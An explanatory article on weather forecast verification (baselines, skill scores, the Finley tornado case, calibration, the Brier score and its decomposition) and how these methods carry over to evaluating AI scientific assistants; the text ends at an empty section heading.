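# Weather forecast verification and the evaluation of AI scientific assistants

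## What do weather services check, and what does an AI scientific assistant produce?

Forecast verification compares forecasts with what happened, by agreed rules, to measure how good the forecasts were. Weather services have done this for more than a century. An AI scientific assistant predicts results, proposes hypotheses, analyses data or chooses experiments for researchers. It is usually built on a language model, a program that learns to produce text by processing very large amounts of it. These assistants are only a few years old, and their developers test them in many ways. Weather forecasts and the outputs of AI assistants often concern something nobody has observed yet, and people have to decide how far to rely on them.

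A good starting point on verification is the online guide by the *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a specialist panel of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather. The panel says the three main reasons to verify forecasts are to track whether they are getting better, to find out what goes wrong so that modellers can fix it, and to compare forecasting systems. It likens a forecast to an experiment, which isn't complete until its outcome has been checked.

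### One forecast, from observations to score

If the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) issues a forecast at midnight on a Monday for the air temperature at midday on Thursday, the forecast has a lead time of 84 hours. European states set up ECMWF in 1975 to produce forecasts ten days ahead, as *Fifty years of data assimilation at ECMWF* recounts.

Forecasting begins with observations from satellites, ground stations, ships, aircraft and balloons. According to ECMWF's *Observations*, the centre receives 800 million of them a day, and about 60 million quality-controlled ones are available to its forecasting system. These still leave gaps, and all of them contain errors. So the centre takes a short forecast made from the previous round of observations and adjusts it slightly, within the laws of physics, until it agrees closely with the new ones, allowing for uncertainty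 in both the forecast and the observations. This step is called data assimilation. Its result, the analysis, is the best available estimate of the state of the atmosphere at that moment, on a grid that covers the globe. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* stresses the importance of the analysis, because every forecast starts from one and errors in the analysis carry over into the forecast.

A weather model then uses the analysis to produce a forecast for Thursday, which the centre issues. On Thursday the centre makes a new analysis from new observations and can start checking the forecast.

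ECMWF checks forecasts of the large-scale flow high above the ground against the new analysis, and forecasts of weather at the ground, such as temperature, against reports from weather stations. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) describes both procedures. For the large-scale flow, ECMWF puts the forecast and the analysis for the same moment on a common grid of 1.5 degrees (about 170 kilometres at the equator) and takes the difference at every point. Weather stations rarely sit on a grid point, so ECMWF estimates the forecast at each station from the four nearest points and corrects it for the difference between the station's altitude and the model's smoothed terrain. It leaves out stations where that difference is 500 metres or more. It also discards any temperature report more than 25 degrees from the forecast, on the assumption that the thermometer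 or the transmission failed.

A single forecast can be accurate by luck, so verifiers average errors over many places and dates. The most common average is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the mean of the squared errors. Errors of 1, 1 and 4 degrees have a mean of 2 but a root mean square of about 2.4, because squaring gives large misses more weight. Haiden and colleagues track such scores as twelve-month running averages, which evens out seasonal differences.

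For a yes-or-no event such as rain, verifiers count hits (the event was forecast and happened), misses (it happened but was not forecast), false alarms (it was forecast but did not happen) and correct forecasts that it would not happen. The WMO panel's teaching example, a made-up year of daily rain forecasts, has 82 hits, 23 misses, 38 false alarms and 222 dry days correctly forecast as dry. The forecaster was right on 83% of days. Whether that is good depends on how a much simpler method would have scored.

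The records of what happened contain errors too. WMO's panel admits that verifiers mostly ignore errors in station reports, which is defensible as long as they are much smaller than the forecast's. The analysis comes partly from the centre's own model. When Haiden and colleagues compare several centres, they score each model against its own analysis, so a model's systematic errors can also appear in the analysis without lowering its score. This matters most at short lead times, when forecast errors are small. Stations avoid the problem but are sparse over much of the globe. ECMWF uses both, and the results can differ. After its November 2024 upgrade, results for the tropics were mixed, especially when Haiden and colleagues scored the forecasts against analyses.

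### The models and their data

A physics-based weather model uses physical equations to predict the state of the atmosphere. It divides the air into boxes and calculates how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture change in each box over short time steps. ECMWF's physics-based model is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS).

A machine-learning weather model does not use the equations. Its developers train it on decades of past weather, adjusting its internal numbers until it can turn the weather at one moment into a good approximation of the weather some hours later. To forecast further ahead, they feed each output back in as the next input. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, date the breakthrough to about 2022, when several such models began to rival the IFS on standard scores. ECMWF put its own into operation in 2025,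 with a single-forecast version in February and an ensemble version in July (Haiden and Chevallier, *Forecast performance 2025*). These models take little computing power to run. The ensemble version needs one graphics processor and less than a minute, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*.

Current machine-learning models still largely depend on traditional models for their starting data and training data, as Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting*.

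Most of that training data is reanalysis. An analysis is a centre's estimate of the weather on the day, made with its current method. A reanalysis re-estimates the weather of past decades with one method throughout, so that changes in the record reflect changes in the weather and not in the method. The best known is ERA5, which ECMWF describes as giving hourly estimates from January 1940 to the present on a 31-kilometre grid. Developers around the world have trained their models on it, according to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026), and a successor, ERA6, is in production.

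An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time. ECMWF's *Data assimilation* explains that the atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting state can grow within days into quite different weather. Because no estimate of the starting state is exact, a single forecast gives no idea of how wrong it might be. ECMWF therefore runs its model many times, with small changes to the starting state and to the model itself. Its *Medium Range Ensemble* describes the current set-up of 50 altered members and one unaltered "control", run on a 9-kilometre grid out to 15 days. If 35 of the 50 altered members have rain on Thursday, the simplest reading is a 70% chance of rain. How far to trust such percentages depends on their calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

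Research papers usually use the abbreviations IFS-ENS and HRES for two ECMWF products. IFS-ENS is the physics-based ensemble just described. HRES was the centre's single high-resolution forecast, which for years was the one machine-learning developers most wanted to beat. It once ran on a finer grid than the ensemble, but since the November 2024 upgrade it has been identical to the ensemble's control forecast. ECMWF declared the name HRES obsolete in its *Forecaster User Guide* in May 2026, but the studies from 2022 to 2025 use it.

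### Three ways for a forecast to be good

Scores measure how well forecasts match observations, which is only part of what people mean by a good forecast. Allan Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, an essay by one of the pioneers of verification, separated three kinds of goodness:

- **Consistency** is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster really thinks. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 60% chance and announces 80%, because the public complains more about an unexpected soaking than about a dry day, is inconsistent.
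- **Quality** is the match between forecasts and observations. This is what verification scores measure.
- **Value** is the benefit, economic or otherwise, that someone gets from making a decision with the forecast in hand.

Consistency is hard for anyone but the forecaster to check, because the forecaster's private judgement leaves no record. When Brooks and Doswell (1996) applied Murphy's scheme to a set of forecasts, they wrote that they could say nothing about consistency. It still matters because, as Murphy showed by example, it directly affects a forecast's quality and value.

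A forecast's quality does not always match its value. The WMO panel gives the example of a detailed model that predicts isolated thunderstorms over a region, where storms do form that afternoon but in different spots. Most standard scores penalize this forecast twice for each storm, once for predicting it where none formed and once for missing it where it did form. Yet a human forecaster who sees the model's map learns that the region should expect scattered storms, which is what the public needs to know. By contrast, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right but helps almost nobody.

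Such cases may not be oddities. Murphy reports in the abstract that the relationship between a forecast's quality and its value to users is nonlinear, and that value may even fall as quality rises if one treats quality as a single number. Quality has several aspects, including average error, bias and the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones, and a given user may care about only one of them. An airport that wants warning of every fog, for example, will accept false alarms that worsen a forecaster's average score.

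### What an AI scientific assistant produces

The outputs of AI scientific assistants vary more than weather forecasts do, so it helps to sort them by what they can be checked against.

**Answers to known questions.** PaperQA2, which the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse released in 2024, searches scientific papers and writes answers with citations. Developers also test general-purpose language models on science exams such as GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. These answers are easy to check because the correct ones are already known, but if they were published before the model's training, the model may be recalling them. Weather modellers face the same problem. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) names overlap between training and test data as a key concern for both AI and traditional models, and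 the planned joint comparison of the two is intended to avoid it.

**Predictions of an experiment's result.** AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind (2024), predicts the three-dimensional shape that proteins form together with the molecules that bind to them. GEARS, from Stanford University (2023), predicts how the activity of thousands of genes in a cell will change when a researcher switches particular genes on or off. A laboratory can measure what each system predicts, so a checker can compute an error as Haiden and colleagues do for temperature. However, someone has to run the experiment first, whereas the weather happens whether or not anyone forecasts it.

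**Hypotheses.** Google's AI co-scientist (2025) is a group of agents (programs that plan and carry out several steps on their own) built on the Gemini language model. Some generate research hypotheses, and others criticise and rank them. FutureHouse's Robin (2025) proposed ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a treatment for a common form of age-related blindness, and researchers then tested the idea in cell cultures. A hypothesis such as "Drug X may help with disease Y" is too vague to score. Adding a test, a threshold for success and preferably a probability turns it into a yes-or-no forecast. Researchers can then count how many of the proposed ideas worked, but half of the rain table would stay empty because they seldom learn about good ideas that the system failed to propose and nobody tested.

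**Choices of experiment.** Coscientist, which chemists at Carnegie Mellon University built on the language model GPT-4 in 2023, planned chemical reactions and ran them on robotic equipment. BioDiscoveryAgent, from Stanford (2024), uses the results so far to pick which genes to alter in the next round of a laboratory screen. Dueben and colleagues think agents may also take over many of the tasks of prioritising, selecting and steering experiments in weather science. A choice of experiment has to be judged against other possible choices, because there is no observation it should match, and normally nobody runs the alternatives. The Stanford group avoided this problem by testing their agent on finished screens, in which every gene's result was already recorded.

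Predictions of results are most like weather forecasts, and Murphy's concept of quality applies to them almost unchanged. Hypotheses come close once someone has rewritten them as predictions. Choosing an experiment is more like the airport manager's decision after reading the fog forecast, so the fair way to judge it is by its value, which is much harder to measure. Most assistants do several of these things in one session, and a good score on exam questions is weak evidence of how well the same system picks the next experiment.

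Weather services developed their verification rules for outcomes that occur at a known time and that thousands of instruments record. Which of those rules also apply to AI systems that predict, propose and choose experiments?

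## What does a forecast have to beat?

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast tornadoes for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Twice a day he judged for each district whether conditions favoured a tornado in the hours ahead. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the three months of results in one table:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
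|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct) | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that anyone could have done better without looking at a weather map. A forecaster who wrote "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Gilbert saw a "serious fallacy" in treating the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult when tornadoes are so rare.

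Finley's forecasts were still useful. The climatologist Wladimir Köppen later compared what followed each kind of forecast. A tornado came after 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of the others, so one was about thirty times more likely when he forecast it. Some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported, since Finley admitted that his 800-odd reporting stations could not cover the territory. Percentage correct misled readers twice, first by making his forecasts look almost perfect and then by making them look worse than always forecasting "no tornado", which never warns anyone.

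### Two replies to Finley

Gilbert's remedy was to set aside the 2,680 easy cases and look only at occasions when someone forecast a tornado or one occurred. There were 28 + 72 + 23 = 123 of these, and Finley had hits on 28. But luck alone would have given him a few. If he had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions, he could have expected 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 hits. Gilbert took these off both the top and the bottom of the fraction:

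(28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) = **0.22**

The philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce started somewhere else. He imagined that an infallible forecaster makes some of the forecasts and that someone guessing at random makes the rest, and he worked out what share the infallible one would need in order to produce Finley's table. The answer turns out to be the share of tornadoes that Finley caught minus the share of tornado-free occasions on which he raised a false alarm:

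28 / 51 − 72 / 2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = **0.52**

Both scores give zero to "never a tornado" and to "always a tornado". Murphy shows that they share essentially the same numerator, so they always give the same answer on whether a forecaster did better than chance, but they differ on how much better because their denominators differ. Gilbert counts the 72 false alarms in full against the 28 hits, while Peirce divides them by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, so they barely lower his score. If Finley had raised another 100 false alarms, Gilbert's score would have halved to 0.11 and Peirce's would have slipped only to 0.49. More generally, the Australian research centre CAWCR notes in *Finley Tornados* that Peirce's score approaches the plain hit rate when an event is rare. Which score suits a user depends on how much harm a false alarm does, and people who have to take shelter at each warning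 would probably prefer Gilbert's.

Meteorologists use both scores today, mostly under other names, because later researchers reinvented them without having read the originals. Gilbert's score is now called the equitable threat score, and Peirce's is called the true skill statistic.

### The skill score

Subtracting what an unskilled method would get is the core of the general skill score, which works with almost any measure:

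skill = (S − S_baseline) / (S_perfect − S_baseline)

Here S is the forecast's score, S_baseline is the score of the simple method on the same cases, and S_perfect is the score of a flawless forecast. A skill of 1 means the forecast was perfect, and 0 means it was no better than the baseline. If the skill is negative, "one might as well use the standard forecast instead", according to EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for forecasters.

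In WMO's made-up year of rain forecasts, 304 out of 365 were correct. Always forecasting "no rain" would have been right on 260 days, so the skill is (304 − 260) / (365 − 260) = 0.42. Finley's tornado forecasts, compared with always forecasting "no tornado", have a skill of (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752) = −0.86. The formula also works for measures where lower is better, with zero error as the perfect score. In EUMeTrain's example, the baseline misses the temperature by 2 degrees on average, so a skill of 0.25 means that the forecast misses by 1.5 degrees on average.

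Comparing a forecaster's score with a baseline helps separate the forecaster's ability from the ease of the task. Without a baseline, Finley's 96.6% looks far better than the rain forecaster's 83%. Comparing the score with a perfect score as well shows how much of the possible improvement the forecaster achieved. A gain of one percentage point is a fiftieth of the possible improvement over a baseline of 50%, but more than half of it over a baseline of 98.2%.

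No forecast can be perfect two weeks ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic, so a skill of 0.3 at that range may be close to the best possible. When the baseline is already nearly perfect, the skill formula divides by a very small number, so a few cases can change the result a lot. The WMO also warns that skill scores can be unstable when there are few forecasts to score.

The bigger problem is that the choice of baseline can determine whether forecasts appear skillful. Someone who issued 100 tornado forecasts at random would have been right 94.7% of the time. Against that baseline, Finley's 96.6% gives a skill score of +0.36, which the mathematician M. H. Doolittle calculated in 1888. The same forecasts, judged by the same measure, are well ahead of this baseline but far behind another.

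### From easy baselines to hard ones

Random guessing is usually the weakest baseline, and the WMO advises meteorologists to use a better one. H. H. Clayton, who verified forecasts in Massachusetts in the 1880s, argued that people already know their local climate, so a forecast has value only if it beats what they could predict from that knowledge.

**Persistence** forecasts no change, so its forecast for Thursday is today's weather. It needs a single observation and is hard to beat an hour ahead or in settled weather. Its errors grow quickly at longer lead times.

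**Climatology** is a forecast of the long-run average for the place and time of year, or of the long-run frequency if the forecast is a probability. The US Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* gives 30 years as the usual period. Climatology is as accurate for a day next month as for tomorrow, so it is easy to beat for tomorrow and hard to beat two weeks out.

**A combination of the two** is harder to beat than either. Suppose the temperature at some town averages 15 degrees at this time of year, with a standard deviation of 4, and today it is 20. Suppose also that the correlation between today's temperature and the temperature three days later is 0.5. Persistence forecasts 20 and climatology forecasts 15. The best mix keeps half of today's departure from normal and forecasts 17.5. If r is the correlation and σ the standard deviation, the mean squared errors are:

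- climatology: σ² = 16
- persistence: 2σ²(1 − r) = 16
- the best mix: σ²(1 − r²) = 12

A weather model with a mean squared error of 8 has a skill of 0.50 against both climatology and persistence, but 0.33 against the mix of the two. Persistence beats climatology only when r is above 0.5.

Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, complained that forecasters had known this for some thirty years and had hardly changed their practice. Meteorologists generally agreed that the baseline should be the most accurate simple method, yet they went on using climatology or persistence alone. Murphy expected the skill scores of many operational forecasts to fall if forecasters switched to a combination of the two. The US National Hurricane Center does use a combined baseline for its track forecasts.

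**The best operational model** is the hardest baseline to beat, and for global forecasts a few days ahead it is normally ECMWF's. ECMWF's lead over other global centres in upper-air forecasts grew in 2025, according to its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. A weather service that already receives ECMWF's forecasts has little use for a new model that beats only climatology. The baseline also changes, because ECMWF upgrades its model once or twice a year.

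### How WeatherBench 2 sets its baselines

Machine-learning researchers needed a common test with credible baselines. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by Google researchers with co-authors from ECMWF, provides one with public data and code. It covers forecasts started twice a day throughout 2020. Like ECMWF, it scores every forecast on a 1.5-degree grid, so that models with coarse grids aren't penalized for their resolution.

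For the lower baseline, the team computes a climatology from ERA5 data for 1990 to 2019, separately for each grid point, day of the year and time of day, and smooths it over a 61-day window to reduce noise. For probability forecasts, they treat the 30 years as a 30-member ensemble, with each year as one possible outcome. Persistence hardly features in the paper.

The upper baselines are HRES and IFS-ENS. The scorecards on Google Research's *WeatherBench 2* website use colour to show how far each model is above or below HRES, or IFS-ENS if the model issues probabilities. The paper also uses the average of the 50 IFS-ENS members as a baseline. This average doesn't look like real weather, because it smooths out storms whose position is uncertain, but it has a low root mean square error.

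Several machine-learning models, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, had lower errors than HRES on many variables. But Rasp and colleagues found that the ensemble average did better than these models after three to six days, which a comparison with HRES alone would not have shown. After about two weeks, IFS-ENS's scores approached those of climatology. For some variables a gap remained, which may reflect real skill or flaws in the climatology, such as the lack of a correction for 30 years of warming.

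### How a poor baseline invents skill

Verifiers like large samples, so they pool forecasts from many places and seasons and compute one score. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, showed that this can make forecasts with no skill appear skillful. They imagined a planet that is all ocean except for two small islands, where forecasting is impossible and the forecaster can only draw temperatures at random from each island's climate. These forecasts have no skill when each island is scored separately, but they appear to have skill when the islands are scored together, and this apparent skill grows with the difference between the two climates.

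Suppose it rains on 90 days out of 100 at a wet site and on 10 out of 100 at a dry site. A forecaster who knows only which site is which forecasts rain every day at the wet site and never at the dry one.

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct "dry" | Gilbert's score | Peirce's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet site | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry site | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Both together | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

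At each site the forecaster issues the same forecast every day and correctly scores zero. In the pooled table it rains on half of the days, so both formulas compare him with someone who doesn't know which site is wet and which is dry. All of his apparent skill comes from knowing this difference.

This happens with real forecasts too. Hamill and Juras used Gilbert's measure to score 25 winters of United States rain forecasts for falls of more than 5 millimetres in a day. The score was about 0.415 with every location in one table. It was about 0.28 when they sorted the locations into six groups by how often such rain falls, scored each group and averaged the scores.

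Pooling also gives some places more weight than others. In a second island experiment, the forecasts were useless on one island and good on the other, where the event was much more common. The islands scored about 0 and 0.53 separately but 0.50 when pooled, because more than 98% of the hits came from the island with good forecasts. Hamill and Juras add that fictitious skill makes it harder to tell a good model from a mediocre one, since it inflates both scores by the same amount.

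They suggest two remedies. Verifiers can score each climate separately and then average the scores, if the samples are large enough. Or they can redefine the event so that it is equally common everywhere, for example "warmer than the local median" instead of "warmer than zero". Either way, verifiers should first check that a climatological forecast scores zero. That check takes minutes, and it would have caught the error in the simpler version of the two island experiments above.

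Doolittle complained in 1888 about averaging percentages over unlike kinds of forecast, and his complaint applies to any test that mixes easy and hard questions. An AI assistant might answer 200 yes-or-no questions about published experiments, half of them easy and half hard. If it gets all the easy ones right and guesses on the hard ones, it scores about 150, or 75%. Its skill is 0.5 relative to coin-flipping, which would score about 100. But a keyword search that finds every easy answer, combined with coin flips on the hard questions, would also score about 150, so the assistant has no skill relative to that method.

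The two-site table also has an exact counterpart in chemistry. Suppose half of a test covers a type of reaction that works nine times in ten, and the other half covers a type that fails nine times in ten. A model that recognises only the type, and predicts its usual outcome, will get 0.80 on Peirce's score. It may have learned nothing about why one reaction works and another of the same type doesn't, which is what a chemist would want to ask it.

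### What makes a baseline fair

A baseline can also be too weak or too strong because it is produced under different conditions from the forecast. It should cover the same cases, use the same information and have the same lead time.

A system and its baseline need to be scored on the same cases, most obviously when the system can decline to answer. If an assistant predicts the results of only 60 out of 100 experiments, it has probably skipped the harder ones, so the baseline has to be scored on the same 60.

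Giving competing forecasts equal information is harder, as WeatherBench 2 shows. Most machine-learning models in that test start from ERA5, which can include later observations. ERA5's analysis for midnight Greenwich time, for example, uses observations made up to nine hours afterwards. The analysis behind HRES had to be ready in time for a real forecast, so it includes observations from only the first three hours afterwards. GraphCast's developers found that the longer look-ahead lowered their model's errors by up to 5%, which matters when models differ by only a few per cent.

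Rasp and colleagues deal with this in two ways. They include forecasts that ECMWF made with an older version of its physics-based model, also starting from ERA5, so that both kinds of model have the same advantage. They also list versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from the operational analysis. Those scored much the same as the originals, so the machine-learning models' good results did not depend on the extra hours.

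A machine-learning model trained on decades of ERA5 also learns to correct systematic errors, such as a valley that always comes out too warm. Raw output from a physics-based model has had no such correction. Weather services have long corrected it afterwards with statistical methods, which Rasp and colleagues say can improve probability forecasts by up to 20% for some variables. They conclude that the fair comparison is with the corrected physics-based forecast, which their first set of comparisons lacked. Statistical correction can also improve machine-learning forecasts. Biegert, Koster and Lerch (2026), in *Probabilistic Benchmarks and Post-Processing for Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, applied it to machine-learning output and got probability forecasts that beat ECMWF's ensemble up to a week ahead for some variables.

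Sometimes a baseline uses information that forecasters could not have had. Gilbert's allowance for lucky hits uses the number of tornadoes in the spring of 1884, 51, which nobody knew in March. Clayton wanted verifiers to use the frequency from earlier years instead. Murphy agrees that using the frequency from the test period makes forecasters look less skilful than they are, because they get no credit for noticing that a season will be unusual.

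Lead time is partly the same issue, because a forecast that starts later can use more information. A persistence forecast for Thursday noon that copies Thursday's breakfast temperature can't be fairly compared with a model that ran on Monday. The ERA5 look-ahead creates a similar problem. A forecast labelled midnight that has used observations from nine in the morning is, in effect, a morning forecast.

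For AI scientific assistants, the closest thing to a lead time is the date their knowledge ends. If a model has read papers up to June and predicts an experiment published in September, its baseline should also use only what was in print by June. The simplest such baseline is the field's climatology, meaning how often similar experiments have worked before. Biologists who predict the effects of switching genes on or off have tried baselines nearly as simple. For a system that chooses experiments, the obvious baseline is a random choice from the same list.

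## When can a stated probability be trusted?

A forecast of a 30% chance of rain is consistent with both a wet day and a dry one. *Radar Maxima* (2025), which describes a system for forecasting heavy rain, points out that a single outcome can't show whether such a forecast was right, so verifiers have to look at many forecasts together. They collect all the days that were given a 30% chance and count the wet ones. If about 30% of those days were wet, about 10% of the days given 10% were wet, and so on for the other probabilities, the forecasts are calibrated and people can trust the probabilities as stated.

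*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a paper from the US Weather Bureau, tabulated 85 rain forecasts. When the stated chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Rain became more frequent as the stated chance rose, so the forecaster could tell wetter days from drier ones, but he needed to "adjust his scale".

### How well calibrated are rain forecasts?

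*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) compares almost 13 million rain probabilities with two years of records from 734 US stations. The forecasts came from the National Weather Service and two private companies, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather. In the warm half of the year, the Weather Service's next-day forecasts of 10% and 90% passed a strict statistical test of calibration, and its forecasts of 20% and 30% very nearly passed. When it forecast probabilities between 40% and 80%, rain fell roughly five percentage points more often than stated. Rounding probably explains some of that gap, because the Weather Service states its probabilities in multiples of ten, and its 40% seemed to cover anything from 40% to 50%.

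The Weather Channel's record was more uneven. In seven central states, over lead times of one to nine days, Bickel and colleagues found:

| Stated chance of rain | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often it rained | 9% | 12% | 18% | 29% | 48% | 56% | 44% | 79% | 84% | 93% | 93% |

The 30% forecasts were almost exactly right. It rained less often after 60% forecasts than after 50% ones because of the long-range forecasts. When the company forecast a 60% chance eight days ahead, it rained only 38% of the time. The company's meteorologists rarely changed forecasts beyond six days, so those numbers came more or less directly from the computer. The company also avoided saying 50%, because it thought people would take it to mean "we don't know". But rain fell in only about 22% of the 12-hour periods in the study,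 so a 50% forecast means rain is more than twice as likely as usual.

More recent figures are better. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology publishes a rainfall range for each place, with a 75% chance of exceeding the lower value and a 25% chance of exceeding the higher one. According to its *Forecast accuracy*, next-day rainfall in 2025–26 exceeded the lower value 79% of the time and the higher value 20% of the time, across more than 500 locations.

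Hamill (2026), in *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created from Hourly Probabilities*, shows how easily combining good probabilities can produce bad ones. He used hourly rain forecasts for the United States to estimate the chance of rain over six hours. The naive method treats the hours as independent, so six hours with a 30% chance of rain each give an 88% chance of at least one wet hour. Because wet hours come in clusters, the true chance is lower. When the naive method gave 90% at a lead time of 12 hours, it rained about 77% of the time. Hamill trained a small neural network to learn how rain in one hour relates to rain in the others, and tested it on 228 days of 2025 held out from training. When the network gave 90%, it rained about 90% of the time. It was less reliable for falls of 10 millimetres or more two days ahead, where forecasts of 80% came true 88% of the time.

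Checking calibration takes many forecasts. Suppose an AI assistant has given a 30% chance of success to each of 50 experiments. Even if its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, luck alone can easily produce anywhere from 9 to 21 successes. Measuring the frequency to within three percentage points takes about 900 independent forecasts like these. Weather services collect millions of forecasts, but those for neighbouring places are not independent because the same storms affect them. Hamill therefore treated each calendar day as one unit when he estimated his margins of error.

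### A score that makes honesty the best policy

Brier wanted a single number for the quality of probability forecasts, and he wanted one that forecasters couldn't improve by saying something they didn't believe. His score is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome x, where x is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (p − x)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his numbers are twice as large.)

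To see why lying doesn't help, suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q and announces p. With probability q it rains and the penalty is (1 − p)². Otherwise the penalty is p². The penalty to expect is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= p² − 2pq + q
= **(p − q)² + q(1 − q)**

The first term is zero when the announced probability p equals the forecaster's true belief q and positive otherwise, and the forecaster has no control over the second term. Announcing the true belief therefore gives the best expected score. A score with this property is proper, and it is strictly proper if, as here, any other announcement gives a worse expected score. A strictly proper score removes one reason for forecasters to be inconsistent in Murphy's sense.

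Many natural-looking scores fail this test. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, use the example of the linear score, which is the absolute difference between p and x. For a forecaster who believes the probability is q, the expected penalty is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, or q + p(1 − 2q). This is linear in p, so unless q is 50%, the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster announces 0% or 100%. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30.

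Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is proper. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

A skill score based on a proper score may not itself be proper. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that forecasters can sometimes game the Brier skill score when its baseline is the frequency of rain in the sample being scored. The problem shrinks as the sample grows, and it doesn't arise if the baseline comes from other data, such as earlier years.

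### Three forecasters and a hundred days

A Brier score mixes two things that a user would like to know separately: whether the probabilities mean what they say, and whether they distinguish wet days from dry ones. Murphy separated them in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Group the forecasts by stated probability. Let f be the probability stated for a group, o the frequency of rain in that group, and b the frequency of rain over all the days. Then:

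Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- Calibration error is the average of (f − o)² over all forecasts.
- Resolution is the average of (o − b)² over all forecasts.
- Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the weather.

Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. Forecaster A says 30% every day. Forecaster B says 10% on 50 days, 5 of them wet, and 50% on the other 50, 25 of them wet. Forecaster C sorts the days into the same two groups but says 0% for the first and 100% for the second.

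| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | **0.21** |
| B: 10% or 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | **0.17** |
| C: 0% or 100% | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.21 | **0.30** |

A is perfectly calibrated but provides no information beyond what is in a climate table. B is also calibrated and knows something about individual days, which gives it a skill score of 0.19 against A. C knows as much as B but is so overconfident that it scores worse than A. The linear score would instead have ranked C best at 0.30, B second at 0.34 and A last at 0.42.

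Anyone who gives only yes-or-no answers is in C's position, because a verifier can only read "yes" as 100% and "no" as 0%.

Small calibration errors have little effect on the score, though, because the penalty is squared. If B had said 5% and 60%, the score would have been 0.176 instead of 0.17. So the five-point errors that Bickel and colleagues found in the Weather Service's forecasts mattered little. In their data, resolution contributed about ten times as much to the skill score as miscalibration subtracted. Resolution also fell as the lead time grew, while calibration hardly changed. That makes sense, because a forecaster who knows less about the future can stay calibrated by keeping closer to the long-run frequency.

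*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the two terms by replacing each stated probability with how often the event occurred when that probability was stated, then scoring the forecasts again. For C, 0% becomes 10% and 100% becomes 50%, which gives B's forecasts and B's score. The calibration error is how much this correction improves C's score, 0.30 − 0.17 = 0.13. The resolution is how much the corrected forecasts improve on climatology, 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04. The same subtraction works for other scores, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that proper scores in general split into calibration and resolution in this way.

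### The reliability diagram

Verifiers usually plot how often the event happened against its stated probability in a reliability diagram, with one dot for each group of forecasts. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. If the dots lie on a flat line at the event's overall frequency, the forecasts have no resolution.

B's two dots are on the diagonal, at 10% and 50%. C's are at 0% and 100% across, but 10% and 50% up. The line through them is much flatter than the diagonal, which is typical of overconfidence. A line steeper than the diagonal means underconfidence. In Murphy's formula, the calibration error is the average squared vertical distance from the dots to the diagonal, and the resolution is the average squared vertical distance from the dots to the horizontal line, with each dot weighted by its number of forecasts.

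A good diagram includes a small histogram of how often the forecaster used each probability, because a dot far from the diagonal may rest on a handful of cases. For heavy rain two days ahead, Hamill had about two million forecasts in the 30% group and only 276 in the 100% group. Griffiths (2020), of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, adds that the calibration and resolution figures also depend on how the verifier groups the forecasts. For probabilities of extreme weather, the groups at the top of the scale can be nearly empty.

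### What recalibration can and can't do

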